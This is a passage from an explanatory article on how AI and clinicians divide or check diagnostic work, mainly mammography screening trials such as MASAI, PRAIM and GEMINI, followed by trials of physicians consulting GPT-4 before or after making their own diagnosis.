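With this measure, the AI would have missed one of the 332 screen-detected cancers, in a woman whom radiologists had recalled after arbitration. At that rate, the Dutch programme would miss about 19 of its 6,303 cancers a year, but this estimate rests on a single case, and the true number could be around 100. The simulation included only 34 interval cancers, so it provides little evidence about whether the AI could make up for this by finding cancers that radiologists miss.

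Verboom and colleagues got this result with an AI that was less accurate than a single radiologist, according to AJMC's *AI assisted mammogram readings reduce radiologist workload maintain performance*. They counted only examinations, so they want further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure the effect on reading time. The AI probably takes over quick examinations, so the radiologists may save less than 40% of their time. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom also cautioned that the numbers might not apply to countries such as the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

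### Why divide cases instead of helping with all of them?

The strongest argument for dividing cases between AI and radiologists comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI predictions did not improve their assessments on average, but the clinical history did.

Seeing the prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain, so the average effect obscures both. Radiologists who give too little weight to a confident prediction lose some of its benefit, and the AI alone would often have done better. An uncertain prediction contains little information, but it still changes the judgment of radiologists who treat it as independent of what they have already seen in the image.

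Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own reading properly, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. Clinicians then don't have to recognise when the AI is wrong, which people found very hard in most of the experiments so far. However, this approach requires a confidence score that is lower when the AI is wrong, and a health system willing to accept errors that no human had a chance to catch.

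The conclusion may not extend to marks on mammograms. A probability can only change how a radiologist judges the image, while a mark can also draw attention to something the radiologist hasn't noticed. Two radiologists who overlook a cancer with a middling score might well have found it if the mark had been on screen.

### Routing between one reader and two

Screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have used AI to divide cases more cautiously. The AI's score determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, so a radiologist still reads every one.

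The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the readers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026.

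| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI reduced reading workload by 44% and that radiologists using it found 29% more cancers.

The interval cancer rate is the best available check on whether AI causes radiologists to miss more cancers, because it includes those that both the AI and the reader overlooked. The trial showed that this rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, as it was designed to, but it did not show a reduction, despite AusDoc's headline. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the true effect could be anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

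The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, though it held for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. MASAI cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the routing. The overall rates also do not show what happened when the AI was wrong. Readers may have missed more of the cancers that the AI scored low than they would have without it, but found enough additional cancers among the rest to raise overall sensitivity.

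Denmark's Capital Region began routing mammograms with AI in November 2021. University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* explains that one experienced radiologist reads the roughly 70% of mammograms with the lowest risk. Two radiologists read the others independently and can use the AI's marks to find suspicious areas. Vejborg's *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026) notes that the image viewer shows the AI's result at the end of the examination, so a radiologist who views the images in order would see them before the score. If the AI and the radiologist disagree about a low-risk mammogram, it goes to a consensus discussion, and radiologists always make the final decision.

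In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before AI was introduced with 58,246 screened afterward.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers detected | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |

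The number of readings fell by 33.5%, or about 670 per 1,000 women. Vejborg estimates that the tests for one recalled woman take as much work as 30 to 50 single readings, so recalling six fewer women per 1,000 saves the work of roughly another 190 to 315 readings.

The Danish comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The women screened with AI had gone a median of 993 days since their previous mammogram, compared with 845 days for those screened before AI was introduced, which gave more cancers time to grow. The longer interval probably does not explain the whole increase in detection, because detection also rose from 0.64% to 0.96% among women with an interval of about two and a half years.

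An editorial described in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* points out that the minimum follow-up of 180 days is too short to assess missed cancers. In-situ cancers also made up a larger share of the cancers detected with AI, so detecting more cancers may not reduce interval cancers. In February 2026, more than four years after the programme began using AI, Vejborg still listed data on interval cancers as the next step.

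### What simulations leave out

A retrospective simulation reuses decisions that radiologists made in ordinary screening, on the assumption that they would decide the same way after the AI had removed some of the cases. But dividing the cases changes both which ones radiologists see and what they know about them.

If the AI removes only likely normal mammograms, a much larger share of the rest will show cancer. In the invented example, dismissing the lowest group would raise the cancer rate among the mammograms left to read from 10 to 29 per 1,000. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that radiologists flagged far more mammograms when half of a test set showed cancer. Radiologists reading the remaining mammograms might therefore find more cancers and raise more false alarms than the simulation predicts.

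Removing the most suspicious mammograms as well brings the cancer rate in the example back to about 11 per 1,000, and Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among the mammograms passed to radiologists as in screening overall. The remaining mammograms are still harder to read, because this removes the obvious cancers as well as the obvious normals. A radiologist could spend weeks reading almost nothing but ambiguous images, and a simulation based on past decisions cannot show how that would affect accuracy.

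Routing to a single reader has the opposite effect. In the Danish programme, the sole reader of low-risk mammograms found cancer in only about one in 3,800, and Gommers notes that cancers are easier to miss when they are rare.

Even when the AI's output is hidden, radiologists can infer some of it from how cases are assigned. A Danish radiologist who knows that nobody else will read a mammogram also knows that the AI scored it low. In a two-threshold system, anyone who receives a case knows that the AI was unsure about it. In the study by Bondi and colleagues, people were more careful with wildlife photographs when they knew that a system had deferred, but clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues still missed more treatments despite knowing this. One remedy would be to also send radiologists some cases that the AI is confident about, so that they couldn't infer its confidence from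 receiving a case.

### Removing the last human reader

Neither MASAI nor the Danish programme tests what happens when no human reads a mammogram, but the Danish programme had earlier simulated this using past screening examinations of 114,421 women. When AI read every examination alone, with its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. If testing each recalled woman took as much work as 30 to 50 readings, the extra tests would have used up half to four fifths of the reading time saved.

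A two-threshold version did much better. The AI cleared the lowest-risk women and recalled those with extremely high scores, and two radiologists read the remaining cases. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for double reading alone, and false alarms fell by 25%. However, when the programme introduced AI, it still had a radiologist read the low-risk cases and did not let the AI recall women directly.

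In the later results, having one radiologist read each of 53,438 low-risk mammograms led to 215 recalls, 14 of which found cancer. Before AI, double reading found one cancer for every 290 or so readings, so the low-risk mammograms took about 13 times as much reading per cancer. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably use that time elsewhere, but here that would have delayed 14 women's diagnoses.

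According to Vejborg, all 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous examination. The radiologists had earlier images to compare, and the AI didn't. Without those images, it could classify these mammograms with high confidence, and no choice of thresholds can make up for the missing information. An AI that compared earlier images might have caught some of these cancers.

When the Dutch simulation came out, Verboom said in an RSNA press release that some women might eventually go home without a radiologist looking at their mammogram, but "We're not there yet". She thought an uncertainty measure and quality control could make it possible.

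Quality control would be difficult, though, because if radiologists stop reading low-risk mammograms, the programme can no longer find out quickly which ones the AI got wrong. Radiologists could read a random tenth of them as a check. At the Danish rate, they would read about 5,300 mammograms to find one or two cancers. If a software update doubled the number of cancers the AI dismissed, they would find about three, which could easily be chance. The programme might have to wait for the interval cancers to notice the change.

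## AI checks after the clinician's read that appear only on disagreement

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence can leave some patients without a human reader. Safety-net review keeps a clinician on every case and adds the AI afterwards, as a check that appears only when the two disagree:

1. The AI analyses the case in the background, and the software stores the result.
2. The clinician reads the case without seeing any AI output and records a decision.
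3. The software compares the decision with the AI's result.
4. If they agree, nothing happens. If they disagree, an alert appears, usually with the location of the suspicious area, and the clinician or a colleague reviews the decision.

When software shows its result after every first read, most results only confirm the clinician's decision. A safety net alerts the clinician only when the software disagrees, so every alert concerns a possible mistake. This should make clinicians take the alerts more seriously, unless too many turn out to be false.

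### Which errors the check can fix

| Clinician | AI | What the clinician sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing | The correct decision stands |
| Wrong | Right | An alert | The clinician can correct the error |
| Right | Wrong | An alert | The clinician may give up a correct decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing | The error stands |

Many systems alert the clinician only when the clinician has called a case normal and the AI rates it suspicious. This reduces the risk that clinicians will abandon correct decisions. A radiologist who finds a cancer that the AI missed, for example, sees no alert that might lead them to drop the finding. The only new error a one-way alert can directly cause is a false alarm.

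Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, show how often each side catches what the other misses. Pairs of German radiologists read mammograms from 15,356 women without AI, while Transpara software analysed the same images separately. Of the 115 cancers they found, the radiologists and the AI both flagged 92, only the radiologists flagged 13, and only the AI flagged 10. Visible AI output does the most damage on cancers like those 13, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Here a blank AI result could not affect the radiologists' search, because they had already finished it. (They did see the AI's results in the consensus meeting, and a cancer that they flagged but the meeting dismissed would not appear in these counts.)

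The absence of an alert can also mean that the AI never analysed the case. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study that tested a safety net in Aberdeen. Images from 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI because of a coding error. The software also could not read about 10% of the examinations it did receive. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (2026) describes a two-week breakdown during which a hospital took 3,610 X-rays. In either case, a radiologist waiting for alerts would have noticed nothing unusual. A small sign that the AI has processed the image, without its result, would solve this problem and give the reader nothing to anchor on.

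Clinicians may also search less carefully if they know that a check will follow. Suppose radiologists working alone find 80 of 100 cancers, and the check catches 30% of those they miss, for a total of 86. If they search less carefully and find only 75 themselves, the total is between 82 and 83. If they find fewer than about 71, the total falls below the original 80. The cancers lost this way would be those that the AI also misses, since an alert can still catch the others.

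No experiment seems to have tested whether this happens. In Aberdeen, routine double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the study, compared with 8.0 in earlier data from the same centre, and recalls were slightly lower. That is mildly reassuring, but de Vries and colleagues point out that pandemic delays may have given cancers longer to grow, and that readers may have been more careful because they knew about the study. Neither explanation helps much in predicting how carefully people would read after two years of routine use.

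### The German PRAIM study

The largest test of a safety net is PRAIM, a study in the German breast screening programme that Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It included 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, which employed some of the authors.

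Vara's viewer puts a "normal" tag in the worklist next to examinations that the AI rates as clearly unsuspicious (57% of examinations). It also has a safety net for the 1.5% that the AI rates as highly suspicious. An alert with the suspicious area marked appears only if the radiologist calls one of these normal, and the radiologist must then keep or change the decision. The remaining examinations get neither a tag nor an alert.

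Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose for every examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two used the AI viewer. Letting radiologists choose caused a serious problem for the analysis. The AI viewer initially lacked a synchronised zoom, and its annotations did not transfer well to the consensus conference, so some radiologists used it only to get quickly through the tagged examinations, which were the easy ones. They then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, which they read without the safety net.

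The examinations read without AI therefore contained more cancer to begin with. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the AI's rating and the pair of radiologists who read them.

| Adjusted results | With the AI viewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers per 1,000 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
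| In-situ cancers per 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The increase in detection was statistically significant, but the difference in recalls was not. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The result depends heavily on the adjustment, since the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. A test using a made-up intervention, which should have had no effect, found almost no remaining bias. Even so, a randomised trial would be much more convincing.

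### What happened to the alerts

The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious. The alert appeared in 2,233 of these, under 1% of all examinations in the group. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (48%). The consensus conference then recalled 541 of the women, of whom 204 had cancer.

There was one cancer for every 11 alerts, a high yield for screening. Among women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, more than twice the share among all recalled women. The 337 false alarms amount to about 1.3 per 1,000 women screened.

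Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers (0.8 per 1,000 women) would otherwise have been missed, but that is only certain if the other radiologist also called the mammogram normal. For most women in the AI group, the other radiologist read without AI and could have flagged the cancer independently. The true number is therefore probably lower than 204.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Until Eisemann and colleagues have two to three years of follow-up data, the 48% acceptance rate could mean that radiologists were good at dismissing false alerts or that they stuck to wrong first readings.

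### Cancers behind a "normal" tag

Radiologists see the "normal" tag before they open the mammogram, so PRAIM did not test an independent first read. They could also infer a higher risk from a missing tag, since radiologists in the AI group found cancer in about one in 64 untagged examinations and one in 7,700 tagged ones. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. But the same bias would make them more likely to miss a cancer that the AI had wrongly tagged.

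The software also rated the examinations in the control group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer. This allows a rough comparison of what radiologists in each group found in examinations the software rated "normal".

| Examinations the AI rated normal | With the AI viewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
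| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers among examinations tagged "normal", compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. Anchoring on the tag could explain the shortfall, but the evidence is weak. The difference is only borderline significant, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with which software, so those read with the AI viewer may have contained fewer cancers. Radiologists using the AI viewer also sent just as many tagged examinations to the consensus conference, which is evidence against careless reading.

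Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Mammograms that look clearly normal are quicker to read anyway, and PRAIM did not measure reading times without AI.

Even if the tag did cause readers to miss 16 cancers, the alerts probably helped them find many more. A programme could keep the alerts and hide the tags. Reading would be somewhat slower, but the AI would not influence the first read. PRAIM cannot show how much better or worse that would be.

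### Checking after both radiologists have finished

Other programmes wait until two radiologists have finished before they show anyone the AI's result. GEMINI hid the result until double reading and any arbitration were over. If the AI had flagged a case for recall and the readers had not, a further group of two or three readers reviewed it.

A Hungarian screening provider introduced a similar check in stages from 2021, and in routine use a single radiologist made the extra review. Lehnen and colleagues sent every mammogram with the AI's top risk score to the ordinary consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a Stockholm trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that also sent mammograms flagged by AI to a consensus discussion. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read the mammograms without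 seeing the others' results, and a flag from any of them was enough to prompt the discussion.

| Programme | Women | Reviews caused by the AI alone | Recalled | Cancers | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |
| Hungary, routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 55,581 | 1,898 | 87 | 19 | 100 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 |

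PRAIM's 11 alerts per cancer is far lower than these figures, but its alerts appeared after only one radiologist had read the mammogram, when there were more missed cancers left to find. PRAIM also reserved its alerts for a smaller share of examinations. In Hungary, a stricter threshold would have cut the reviews from 1,186 to 457 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers.

In GEMINI, 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and together the reviews added about 6% to the total reading workload. When readers dismissed a flag, more than half the time it was because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. Quick reviews also carry a risk. Three of the 11 cancers were found in reviews of 30 seconds or less, and a reader used to dismissing a hundred flags for every cancer could easily dismiss a cancer.

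Four of the 11 cancers in GEMINI had gone through arbitration before the AI flagged them. Human readers had disagreed about these women and decided against recall, so an AI flag can reverse a judgement as well as reveal an oversight.

Cancers that only the AI finds may be less dangerous than the average cancer. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, all nine invasive ones were of a type that tends to grow slowly, and some might never have harmed the woman. The GEMINI results are more encouraging, because seven of the 11 cancers were invasive and three of the four in-situ cancers were high-grade. Both studies found too few of these cancers to settle the question.

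### Replacing one of the two readers

An AI that reads independently can also replace one radiologist, which saves work. The three readers in ScreenTrustCAD worked separately, so Dembrower and colleagues could compare different combinations of them on the same women.

| Who read first | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
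| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with the AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did. Consensus discussions rose by 21% but recalls fell by 4%, so the panel dismissed most of the additional false alarms. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have gained the programme 19 cancers that only the AI flagged and lost eight that only the second radiologist flagged. If the AI and the remaining radiologist both miss a cancer, there is no disagreement to trigger another review.

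*AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) compared an independent AI reader with AI output visible during the read. Twenty-six radiologists read 150 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. With Lunit's output on screen, their average sensitivity was 84.5% and their specificity was 90.8%. Combining each radiologist's unaided reading with a separate AI reading instead gave a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 83.0%. In that set, keeping the AI separate, with no one to resolve disagreements, would catch about two more cancers and raise about nine more false alarms.

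### How anchoring returns at arbitration

The people who settle a disagreement see more than the original readers did. In ScreenTrustCAD, the consensus panel saw the AI's score and marks and the two radiologists' decisions. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how often the panel recalled women, broken down by who had flagged the mammogram.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
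|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel was a third as likely to recall a woman flagged only by the AI as one flagged only by a single radiologist, but the women it recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those it recalled on a single radiologist's. It also recalled more than half of the women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI, almost all of them healthy. These decisions look much more like anchoring on colleagues than deference to the AI. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two radiologists had found nothing made the panel lean against recall.

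The high cancer rate among women recalled after AI-only flags doesn't prove that the panel dismissed too many flags, because it may have been good at picking out the few convincing ones. To find out, researchers need to know what happened to the women the panel did not recall.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original second reader with Google's AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The researchers used 39 months of follow-up to count interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round, both of which routine screening had missed.

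| Share of later cancers | Flagged by either first-stage reader | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, two human readers | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Interval cancers, one human and AI | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers, two human readers | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Next-round cancers, one human and AI | 34.0% | 8.1% |

With the AI, the first stage flagged more than twice as many of these cancers, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. Based on the published percentages, the arbitrators recalled about 31 of the 124 later cancers flagged by the human and AI pair (25%), compared with 21 of the 51 flagged by two humans (41%), so the AI arm still recalled ten more.

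Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, but not all of these decisions should count as mistakes. Of the 84 women for whom experts had marked the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, so the arbitrators rejected a false mark. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these are the clearest missed opportunities. The overruled cases were also more likely to come with earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators often said had changed their decision, and a cancer is easy to dismiss when it looks the same as it did three years earlier.

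Arbitrators also undo some of the gains that simulations predict. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a simulation predicted that replacing the second reader with the same version of Google's software would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found a statistically non-significant increase of about 3%. The women and screening centres were different, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap. But simulations usually assume that nobody has influenced the arbitrator. Baek and colleagues, for example, settled each disagreement about a retinal photograph with a label that the arbitrating specialist had recorded before seeing anyone else's.

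In the experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four second readers reviewed mammograms from 220 women and saw the first reader's opinion and marks on every case. They corrected wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones, mainly because they removed more of the AI's false marks.

Some of this was general distrust of the AI. The second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 the first reader was the AI. They also corrected first readers' false alarms more often (49%) than their misses (38%). False marks on things that really do look like tumours are hard to dismiss, whoever made them. The second readers removed only 21% of false marks on masses, compared with 63% of those on large, benign calcifications.

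Hiding whether a flag came from the AI may not make arbitrators treat it more fairly. In this experiment, second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the first read and in 13.6% when they didn't. Knowing the source did not make them noticeably more likely to reject correct AI marks, since seven of the 13 dismissed cancers came from cases with disclosure and six from cases without. Hiding the colleagues' verdicts may be a better idea, because an arbitrator who saw only the image and the marked area would have no reason to assume that two other people had already ruled out cancer there.

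### Checking finished reports in general radiology

Outside screening, the check usually compares the AI's result with a written report. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (2022) describes such a check for bleeding in the brain. Language-processing software picks out CT reports that mention no bleed, AI analyses the matching scans, and a neuroradiologist reviews any scan where the AI finds one. A hospital can run the check within minutes, when it could still change the patient's treatment, or months later as quality control.

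The yield depends heavily on the task. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024), software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports and found discrepancies in 5,289 (21%). A radiologist reviewed them all and confirmed 47 clinically relevant missed findings, or one for every 113 discrepancies. Some discrepancies came from the wording of the reports. If a radiologist writes "known extensive disease" without listing each abnormality, the software flags the unlisted ones even though the radiologist has not overlooked them.

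The reviewer needed about three seconds per case and less than five hours in total, or around six minutes of a radiologist's time for each missed finding. That seems well worth it if the reviewer stays alert. The same flags would be much more disruptive if they interrupted the reporting radiologist after one in every five X-rays.

The 47 missed findings amount to 0.2% of the X-rays. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (2023) cites an estimate that radiologists miss findings in 3% to 5% of everyday work. Many of those misses are probably too minor to matter, but there must also have been findings that the check didn't reveal because both the AI and the radiologist missed them.

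For lung nodules on CT, comparing every detail flagged most examinations but found almost no reports that might need correcting. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compared the presence, number, size and location of nodules and found at least one difference between the AI's output and the report in 546 of 650 examinations. A chest radiologist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two examinations, so only one in 273 reviews found a report that might need correcting. If the reviewer had the report at hand, some of that agreement may itself be anchoring. The more obvious problem is that the comparison counted trivial differences. In 206 of the 546 examinations, the differences did not involve a nodule that would have affected the patient's care.

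Researchers sometimes have to limit the reviews for the same reason. In a randomised trial of AI for chest X-rays, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), specialists reviewed all discrepancies that could indicate cancer or another serious problem, but only 1,000 discrepancies involving an enlarged heart.

Fractures are a better target. In the rib fracture study, researchers picked 11 cases in which the AI had flagged a fracture that the report didn't mention, and CT confirmed seven of them. Because the cases were selected, this is not a true rate. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) gives a fuller count, from a month before radiologists at the hospital had AI. The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 182 of 1,174 cases. The AI was wrong in 109 cases in total, so the radiologist must have been wrong in at least 73 of the disagreements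 (40%). Even if some of those errors were false alarms, reviewing the disagreements would correct a mistake at least once every two or three cases. More than half of the 1,174 cases had a fracture, and radiologists usually report whether a bone is broken clearly enough for software to check.

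## Diagnosing before consulting a language model

CAD software analyses only the mammogram, so its marks don't depend on what the radiologist thinks. A language model responds to whatever a doctor types, and doctors often type what they already suspect. If a doctor makes a diagnosis before consulting the model, that diagnosis can change the model's answer.

Doctors usually ask these models for a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and test results, normally with the most likely first. The model gives reasons for each diagnosis and often suggests the next tests or treatments. A reader can examine the spot where a false mark appears on an image, but a wrong diagnosis comes with an argument built from real details of the case. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study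 that tested this directly.

Some doctors already diagnose first without software requiring it. General-practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically worked out their own ideas and then used a language model to check or challenge them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

### Early trials

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave one group of physicians access to GPT-4 and another only conventional resources. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% on the same cases, but physicians gained almost nothing from access to it, perhaps partly because they lacked practice in prompting. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which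 physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-management decisions but took longer.

The physicians in the 2024 trial could consult GPT-4 at any time, whereas the clinicians in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) first wrote a differential diagnosis unaided and then revised it with a Google model. The share of lists with the top quality score rose from 29% to 49% after revision. Writing their own diagnoses first didn't stop these clinicians from using the model's suggestions.

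### GPT-4 before or after the physician's own diagnosis

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 customised with detailed instructions but not retrained.

The 43 physicians in the AI-second group worked as follows:

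1. They listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. They could use sources such as PubMed or Google, but no AI.
2. They pasted the case and their answers into the system.
3. The system gave its own analysis, with five diagnoses and seven next steps, and then a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.
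4. They could discuss the case with the system, and then had to keep or revise their answers.

The other 27 physicians pasted in the case at the start and read GPT-4's analysis before giving any answer. The comparison table was optional for them.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, GPT-4 second | 82% |
| Physicians, GPT-4 first | 85% |
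| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

(The article's abstract gives 90% for GPT-4 alone, which appears to be the median.)

Both orders clearly outperformed conventional resources. The three-point gap between them could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. The two groups did equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

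In the AI-second group, scores on the actionable decisions rose after physicians consulted the AI in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12 (8%), mostly by small amounts. In total, physicians gained 102 points on these decisions and lost 13.

Physicians in the AI-first group never recorded an unaided answer, so it is unknown how often GPT-4 led them to abandon a correct one. This may have happened more or less often than in the AI-second group, so the 8% doesn't show that consulting the AI second is riskier.

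The trial also cannot show which order is safer when the model is wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in GPT-4's advice and did not report results separately for the cases it got wrong. GPT-4 did make some real errors. For example, one physician noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever at 99.6 °F, which is below the usual cut-off. But GPT-4 alone scored 12 points higher than the average physician, so any order that made physicians follow it more would probably have raised their scores. The breast ultrasound experiment by Barinov and colleagues had the same problem.

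Diagnosing first also took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. Six physicians in the AI-second group sometimes departed from the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Without those six, the AI-second group averaged 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than the AI-first group.

### Trials in which the advice was wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and checking language models, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Half of them received the advice unaltered, while the other half received advice into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

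| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 points. The 73.3% average also includes the three cases with unaltered advice. If physicians in that group scored 84.9% on those cases, they averaged about 62% on the three with altered advice, a drop of 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

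Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this trial compares wrong advice with right advice. Nobody diagnosed the cases without AI, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. The physicians also chose when to consult GPT-4o, so the trial cannot show whether diagnosing first would have protected them from the wrong advice.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did have an unaided comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, while an assistant based on GPT-4o followed the conversation. In 140 consultations the doctors saw its suggestions throughout. In the other 120 it ran in the background and they saw nothing. (One of the authors works for Medsys AI, the assistant's manufacturer.)

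| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI right: doctor gave the same right diagnosis | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 57% of the time if they saw its advice and 40% of the time if the advice was hidden, so following the advice doesn't explain all of the matching errors. The 17-point difference is an upper limit for h, since some of these doctors might otherwise have given a different wrong diagnosis. b is about 18 points, so the AI could be wrong in about half of consultations before it did more harm than good, and here it was wrong in 38%. These estimates are rough because the difference on wrong advice was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, seeing the suggestions lowered accuracy by about eight points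 on the easiest quarter of cases, where doctors had little to gain.

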